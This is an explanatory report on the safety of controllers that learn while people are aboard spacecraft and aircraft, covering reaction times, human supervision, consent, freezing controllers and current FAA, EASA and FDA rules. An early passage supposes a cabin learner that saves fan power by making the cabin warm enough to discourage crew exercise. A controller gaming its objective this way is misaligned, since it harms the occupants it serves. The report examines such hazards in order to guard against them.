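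A harder problem is that a learner can sometimes do better by changing what people do. In the 2001 simulation, the learner chose the crew's activity level, among other settings. A real cabin controller might control only the fan and the temperature, but a warm cabin could discourage exercise, which would reduce carbon dioxide and save fan power. The air would stay within its limits while the astronauts lost the exercise they need to protect their bones and muscles. Engineers would therefore have to protect the crew's routine as well as their air.

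### How fast a person can step in

A person can stop a failing trial only if they can notice the hazard, decide what to do and act while the plant still has time to recover.

The best evidence on reaction times comes from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles about drivers taking back control from automated cars. In one analysis of 520 cases, the mean time before a driver deliberately steered or braked ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. A system designed around the average would leave too little time for drivers who take far longer. Very early warnings can backfire, because drivers may treat them as false alarms.

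A car's margin of safety may keep shrinking after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. A closing car keeps closing until the brakes take effect, so this doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse, but it does mean that a handover has to begin with some margin to spare.

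Pilots may need longer to respond when a failure startles them. According to Vector (2017), a New Zealand aviation safety magazine, they can take up to 30 seconds to think clearly, and only five of 18 pilots responded well in a simulator study. SKYbrary's *Startle Reflex* gives the example of an Airbus A330 lost over the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected in cruise, and the pilot flying failed to hold the aircraft's already steady attitude. Having enough time did not save the aircraft, which hit the sea more than four minutes later.

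The US rules for evaluating autopilot faults in airliners (eCFR) assume that the pilot starts to correct them "within a reasonable period of time". In its guidance, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, asks manufacturers to identify the response they assume. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the aircraft makers' association GAMA (2023) made pilot response time one of twelve topics for new recommendations.

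The available time differs greatly between aircraft and cabins:

| Hazard | Time available |
|---|---|
| X-15, from the start of the control oscillation to break-up | 17 seconds |
| Cabin with a failed scrubber, all four crew exercising hard | 7 minutes |
| Cabin with a failed scrubber, crew at average output | 48 minutes |

The cabin figures are the times for carbon dioxide to rise from 2.0 to 2.58 mmHg. An astronaut who is awake and hears an alarm can start the backup scrubber in that time. In an aircraft, an automatic trip often has to act first, with a safety pilot as backup, as on the X-62A.

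Engineers on Earth could not reliably do this job for a Mars crew. At the crew's highest allowed output, the cabin takes 42 minutes to reach 2.58 mmHg. A 20-minute signal delay each way would leave the engineers less than two minutes to decide.

Slow hazards are easier to stop but harder to notice. The FAA distinguishes a "hardover", in which a control suddenly moves all the way, from a "slowover", in which it drifts and may go unrecognised for too long. Carbon dioxide also builds up gradually, and it may affect the people who are supposed to notice it, though the evidence is mixed. *Characterization of How CO2 Level May Impact Crew Performance* (Beard, 2020) concludes that raised levels could make it harder for a crew to handle emergencies alone. But NASA's brief cites three studies, including one of submariners, that found no clear decline in thinking at levels typical of spacecraft.

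Astronauts practise recognising their own symptoms of carbon dioxide exposure. *Carbon Dioxide Physiological Training at NASA* (Law, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes sessions in which they breathe up to 8% carbon dioxide, or about 60 mmHg. That is 20 times the example cabin's ceiling, so a crew should not rely on symptoms to detect that a trial has gone slightly too far.

The crew may also be busy. Beard cites an estimate that in the space station's first two years, events that could have led to the loss of the crew or the mission occurred about every two months. About a third were time-critical. A learning controller should therefore suspend its trials whenever another emergency begins.

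### Supervising a learner

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person could prevent every serious mistake while a program learned. For four and a half hours, a person watched the program play slowed-down video games and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe, such as losing a life. A second program then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. In two games with simple catastrophes, the first program caused none. In a third, more complex game, the rate of catastrophes fell to a fiftieth.

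A learner that lost points for catastrophes, but could still cause them, never stopped causing them. In Pong, it kept forgetting the penalty and had to cause more catastrophes to relearn it. This is further evidence that penalties alone are not enough when people are aboard.

Human supervision takes a lot of work, though. Saunders and colleagues estimated that supervising some other games would take years of a person's time. A cabin controller that acts every six minutes sends 240 commands a day, or 43,200 in a 180-day mission. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) lists fatigue, delay and cost as the limits of constant supervision.

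Supervisors also tend to wait before intervening. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) observed eight people supervising a simulated robot. They usually stepped in when the robot's progress stalled, not after a single bad move, and their corrections were often poor. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found that a supervisor in simulated driving sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover, then took over too late to prevent a crash. The learner also gains less from a late correction, because it shows how to avoid the crash but not how to avoid the drift that led to it.

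A cabin trial could save power and appear to be going well for an hour while the air slowly got worse. Engineers should therefore decide in advance at what point to stop the trial, instead of leaving that to someone's judgement while it is running.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends keeping separate records of four human roles: taking control, correcting the learner, auditing results and approving changes. On a Mars flight, the crew would have to take control, because that cannot wait for a signal from Earth. Engineers on Earth could still audit each trial and approve the next one.

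### Inspecting and instructing the controller

Kortenkamp and colleagues required a learning system to be "inspectable and instructable" but left open how to make it so. In the cabin, an astronaut could inspect the learner by reading its current estimate of the scrubber's effectiveness and the data behind it. The astronaut could instruct it by entering that the scrubber has a new filter, or by forbidding trials while a crewmate is ill. The safety filter should still check the resulting commands, because a tired astronaut can give a bad instruction.

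A single number is easy to inspect, but a neural network may contain millions of them. People can still examine how such a controller behaves. The 2001 team plotted the first hundred hours of the 702-hour mission, discovered the refill strategy behind it, and then used that strategy to redesign their other learner. This worked because the simulated habitat had only a few quantities to plot.

### Settings that only the wearer can judge

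Sometimes a controller learns from the occupant's opinion. In *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020), a learning algorithm chose how a powered exoskeleton, a pair of motorised legs intended for people with paralysis, walked with a person inside. Three people without disabilities each tried 40 gaits, chosen from 1,750 combinations of step length, step duration and pelvis movement. They rated each gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" meant that the gait felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat it.

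The learner used these ratings to mark out a region to avoid. It fitted a Gaussian process to them and tried a gait only if

μ + 0.45·σ > b

where μ is the predicted score, σ is its standard deviation and b is the boundary between "very bad" and "bad". A safety bound would subtract the uncertainty instead of adding it. Suppose a gait's predicted score is 0.2 below the boundary, with a standard deviation of 1. This learner may try it, because 0.45 is more than 0.2. A cautious learner with a confidence multiplier of 2 would require a predicted score at least 2 above the boundary.

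Li and colleagues chose the optimistic rule because an occasional bad gait was tolerable in their setting, but the same rule would be indefensible for controlling cabin air. The wearers also disagreed about step length and duration, so one person's ratings could not be used to set limits for another.

Self-reports work less well for harm that people may not feel. Someone with paralysis may have little sensation in their legs and so not notice that a gait is harming them. Headaches would also be a poor guide for a controller learning to run a cabin, because they are seldom reported. The space station records that NASA analysed had 46 days with reported headaches and 1,670 without.

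### Who has agreed to the trial

People's ability to refuse a trial varies widely:

| Person | Agreement | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilot | Accepts each test as part of the job | Switches the controller off and lands |
| Astronaut | Accepts the mission, perhaps not each trial | None in deep space, except ending the trial |
| Airline passenger | Buys a ticket, usually knowing nothing of the controller | None until landing |
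| Office worker | Usually gives none | Leaves the building |

US federal rules on human research define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. They also cover changes made to a person's surroundings for research. Exploration by a life support controller seems to fit, because it changes the air people breathe to learn something, and the readings show when they sleep and exercise. If so, the occupants are research subjects, who are entitled to an explanation and an ethics review, and may withdraw.

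The reply is that engineers have always tuned machines with people around. A technician who adjusts an office's ventilation tries a setting and watches the result without seeking ethics review. The aim is to run that building well, and the data concern the equipment. The federal rules also apply mainly to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. The cooling trials in occupied buildings fit this reply fairly well, since they measured the plant's energy use and not the occupants.

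Both arguments depend on a trial's purpose, which is a poor guide to its danger. Teegavarapu and colleagues obtained ethics approval for a study in which people supervised a robot that existed only in simulation. Li and colleagues also worked under an ethics board. A learning controller that manages the air in an office may get no such review. A better test for crewed systems is whether a trial adds risk that normal operation would not, and whether the occupants can refuse it. By this test, small changes to a chiller's target temperature are tuning, while stopping a spacecraft's fan to see how fast carbon dioxide rises is an experiment on the crew.

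US rules for commercial spaceflight require operators to tell passengers in writing what the known hazards are and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers must then consent in writing. An operator cannot fully describe a controller that will change during the flight, but it can describe the limits on the controller, the backup and who may stop a trial. It can also state the maximum number of trials, which matters because the small risks from each trial add up.

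The hardest part of consent in deep space is withdrawing it. A research subject can normally leave a study at any time without penalty, but four astronauts share the same air. If one of them refuses, the trials have to stop for all four. That astronaut may also worry about letting down the crew or losing a place on a future flight, so the crew should agree before launch on a way to refuse privately.

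## Whether to freeze the controller in service

A crew has much less to agree to if the controller is frozen, meaning that it does not revise its rule while people depend on it. It may have learned that rule before the trip, in a simulator or from past flights. Aviation regulators currently favour frozen controllers.

### The argument for freezing

The argument has three premises:

1. Approval rests on evidence about a fixed design. Engineers test and analyse one version of a controller, and the regulator approves that version.
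2. A controller that changes in service is no longer the version they tested.
3. Nobody's life should depend on a controller that lacks such evidence.

It follows that the controller must not change while people are aboard.

The argument for freezing the controller holds even if learning helps on average. If 99 updates in 100 were improvements, a crew would still have no test results for the update their controller had just made. Some updates do make a controller perform worse, as happened with the redesigned Q-learner in the 2001 habitat simulation.

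Freezing also lets evidence build up. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 100,000 hours, operators need about 300,000 hours without a failure. Two hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year with the same frozen controller reach that total in six months. If every aircraft's controller has learned separately, each needs its own 300,000 hours, which would take 100 years. Freezing helps much less in this respect on a spacecraft, which may be the only one of its kind.

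Freezing the controller would also make it easier to assign responsibility. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) notes that aviation regulation relies on designers taking responsibility for their designs. If a controller kept learning after delivery, each airline's routes, weather and maintenance would help shape the rule it follows, and it would be harder to decide who should be held responsible if that rule were bad.

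### Objections to the premises

The second premise is incomplete because a learning controller is also a fixed program. The procedure that updates its learned numbers stays the same, so engineers could test that procedure. The FAA accepts in principle that the evidence has to cover the learning itself, since nobody can qualify every version of a learning system.

A controller that keeps learning in service is harder to test because there are more cases to cover. Suppose engineers test a fan controller with a frozen rule at 100 cabin pressures. If the controller can also learn two numbers, each with 100 possible values, testing every combination takes a million tests. A neural network has thousands of such numbers or more.

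Human pilots also keep learning between required checks, and regulators accept this. But those checks work partly because examiners know how people tend to fail. The FAA warns against treating AI as a person because its malfunctions are notably different from a human's.

Freezing does not fully secure the first premise either. Engineers can trace each part of a conventional program's design back to a requirement. According to the FAA, they cannot do this for the weights of a neural network, so existing guidance is inadequate even for a network that never changes.

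The most common objection to freezing a controller is that the plant will change afterward. In the example cabin, freezing the controller mainly reduces efficiency if the change is ordinary wear. At the crew's highest allowed output, the frozen feedback rule described earlier keeps carbon dioxide at or below the recoverable limit of 2.58 mmHg until the scrubber has lost about 43% of its effectiveness. A perfect learner could extend this only to 55%, because beyond that even full fan speed cannot keep carbon dioxide within the limit. A conventional controller that accumulates the error over time would also reach 55%, without learning.

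The objection is much stronger when damage changes how the plant responds to commands. Konatala and colleagues designed the Citation's learning controller with such faults in mind, and they point out that loss of control in flight is a leading cause of fatal accidents.

Such a fault may also leave no time for re-approval. A crew with a damaged tail may have only minutes, and testing and approving a new controller takes far longer. Engineers can prepare frozen controllers to switch to when a foreseen fault occurs, such as a jammed rudder, but they can't do this for faults they did not foresee.

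### What the rules say in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. The agency says learning during operations is "not permitted in certified environments" at this stage, in a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers may retrain a system offline and install the new version through a controlled, documented process. These rules are not yet in force. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

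EASA (2026) has also drafted guidance that covers reinforcement learning for the first time, with comments due by 12 August. Covering reinforcement learning does not by itself allow controllers to learn in service, because a policy trained this way can be frozen before it flies.

The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays the same in operation, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. In its roadmap, the agency treats learning AI as a lower-priority research topic and expects it to remain at the earliest stage of readiness for more than three years. It says learning systems may need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, so a policy change does not seem imminent.

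The draft industry standard that both regulators have been waiting for also excludes models that adapt after training, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It covers only models trained offline on labelled examples. The committee left reinforcement learning for a second edition. It had planned to publish the first in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A study of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

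Freezing is therefore necessary for approval under these plans, but not sufficient. Aviation engineers grade equipment from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The draft standard covers nothing above level C. EASA's 2024 guidance likewise ruled out even frozen machine learning at levels A and B for the time being. A learned controller for an airliner's cabin pressure would probably be level A or B.

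Konatala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no adaptive flight controller had FAA certification for use in US national airspace. None has become publicly known since, and the FAA has not established a standard process for certifying one. The many certified autopilots that change their gains with speed and altitude do not count as adaptive here, because engineers fix that schedule in advance.

The EU's AI Act is more permissive than EASA's proposal. Article 15 allows high-risk systems to go on learning in service. Developers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the data the system later learns from, and must deal with any such feedback loops. These loops are a problem for a cabin controller because its own fan commands determine which data it sees. Article 15 applies to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which requires EU lawmakers to take it into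 account when they write aviation rules. EASA presents its proposal as a response to that part of the Act.

The 2017 version of NASA's human-rating requirements has no rule specifically about controllers that learn. A crewed spacecraft must tolerate failures and be able to contain hazardous behaviour by critical software. The crew must be able to override the automation unless doing so would itself cause a catastrophe. A learning controller with a good override could in principle meet these requirements, but usual practice is stricter. Kenneth Stewart, who worked on the Astrobee trial, told GovCIO Media & Research that a mathematical proof is usually a prerequisite for spacecraft control algorithms.

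### Four middle courses

Between a controller that never changes and one that changes freely, engineers have several options:

| Course | Evidence it needs | Who bears the remaining risk | Objection left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the ground between uses | Tests of each new version | People on the new version's first trips | A fault may develop during a trip |
| Staged release | A good record at each stage | The earliest users | Rare failures may not appear in time |
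| Approving the override | Tests of the monitor and the backup | Everyone aboard, if either fails | Damage may disable the backup too |
| Approving a range of changes | Tests that cover the whole range | Everyone aboard, if the range is too wide | The plant may change in a way nobody planned for |

Learning on the ground already fits the FAA's approach. A designer may record data in service, use it to train a new version, and install that version once it has gone through safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this requirement limits how often designers can update a system, and it wants methods that match the amount of testing to the size of the change. A civil aircraft without safety trips like the X-62A's would need much more testing between updates than the X-62A did.

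Learning on the ground can keep up with slow wear even on the way to Mars. Suppose the rate at which the scrubber removes carbon dioxide falls by 0.0005 kg an hour each day. A communication blackout lasts two weeks, and engineers then need another week to test an update. By the time it arrives, the removal rate has fallen by about 0.01 kg an hour, or 6% of what the crew produce on average. The frozen rule can tolerate a loss several times as large. But the update would arrive too late if the inlet became blocked in an afternoon.

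A frozen controller can also experiment. Engineers could approve a fixed probing signal for the controller to send to the fan every night, and have the results sent to Earth. The controller would keep following the same tested rule, and all the learning would happen on the ground. This separates two risks that the 2001 argument combined. The crew would still face the risk of each trial, but not the risk that the controller learns a wrong rule and applies it before anyone has checked it.

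Staged release limits the harm an undiscovered fault can do. The FAA encourages companies to start with experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would be minor. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post about EASA's latest draft, the agency would also let systems gather experience in "shadow operations".

Aboard a single spacecraft, engineers can instead increase the controller's authority in stages. The controller might at first adjust the fan by at most 2 percentage points, then 5, then 10. But after 100 nights without a failure, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3% a night. The count should restart at each stage, because more authority allows new kinds of failure, and one 100-night stage would take more than half of a 180-day mission. The record is also less informative if the controller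 keeps learning, since part of it comes from versions that no longer exist. Staged release therefore works best for a series of frozen versions in a large fleet, and the earliest users should know that they are going first.

**Approving the override** shifts the burden of proof from the learner to the override. The standard ASTM F3269 describes how to do this for aircraft, using a monitor and a trusted backup as in the Simplex arrangement. Engineers have to show that the monitor acts early enough and that the backup works from every state in which the monitor might activate it.

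The FAA is studying this approach for learned systems and asks why the backup shouldn't run all the time if it can guarantee safety. One answer is that the learner performs better. In the cabin, the backup might use more power or consume canisters that nobody can replace. But then the crew have to accept some added risk in exchange for efficiency. The other answer is that the learner can cope with damage that a conventional controller could not handle. In that case, the backup may not work in the situations where the learner most needs it.

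How serious this is depends on what the backup shares with the plant. The cabin's backup scrubber is a separate machine, and the limit of 2.58 mmHg already assumes that the main one has failed, so the override stays valid however badly the main scrubber clogs, as long as the two scrubbers don't share an inlet or a sensor. An aircraft's backup controller has to use the same wings and control surfaces as the learner. If damage has changed them, the engineers' evidence for the backup no longer applies.

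**Approving a range of changes in advance** is established practice for medical devices in the United States. A law of December 2022 allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In guidance it completed two years later, the agency asks for three things:

1. A description of the changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and installing each change, including the results it must achieve.
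3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The maker can then make those changes without a new application. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, but the device has to keep its original intended use. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning. If the provider determined a change in advance and documented it at the first assessment, the change does not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

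A plan for the cabin might let the learner choose a baseline fan speed between 40% and 70%, and a correction between 3 and 7 percentage points for every 0.1 mmHg above the setpoint. Above the setpoint, raising either number lowers the pressure, so the pressure is highest when both are at their minimum. If the scrubber has also lost 20% of its effectiveness and the crew are at their highest allowed output, the pressure settles at 2.55 mmHg. This one case is enough to show that every combination in the plan keeps the settled pressure below 2.58 mmHg. Engineers would also need to check that the strongest correction does not make the loop oscillate, and that the controller stays stable while it moves between settings.

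This works because the learner can change only two numbers, and engineers know which way each one pushes the pressure. A neural network with thousands of adjustable weights has no obvious worst case to test. NASA's Space Launch System, which launched its first crew in April 2026, shows how much adaptation engineers have been willing to build into a crewed vehicle. Its autopilot design includes the bounded adaptive gain that NASA tested on an F/A-18.

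### The fault that nobody planned for

None of the four courses helps much if neither the approved controller nor its backup can handle an unforeseen fault and there is no time to consult anyone on the ground. The argument for freezing is also weakest here. Its first premise is that the frozen controller is preferable because engineers have tested it, but they tested it on an undamaged plant. After such a fault, the crew have to choose between the frozen controller and one that can adapt, without evidence that either works on the damaged plant.

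This supports carrying a learner that stays switched off until everything else has failed. The Citation's controller is a candidate for that role, though it sometimes missed its specification even on an undamaged aircraft. The switch that turns the learner on would matter as much as the learner itself. If a fault of this kind occurred once in 10 million flights and the learner saved half of the affected aircraft, it would prevent one crash in every 20 million flights. If it also took over by mistake once in a million flights, and one in 20 of those mistakes ended in a crash, it would cause as many crashes as it prevented.

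Certification has traditionally given little credit for accidents that a system might prevent. According to mefby, EASA's latest draft would change this by letting a system that makes flying safer overall qualify at an assurance level one step lower. The concession would not apply where a failure could be catastrophic, so a learning controller with full control of an aircraft in an emergency would probably not benefit.
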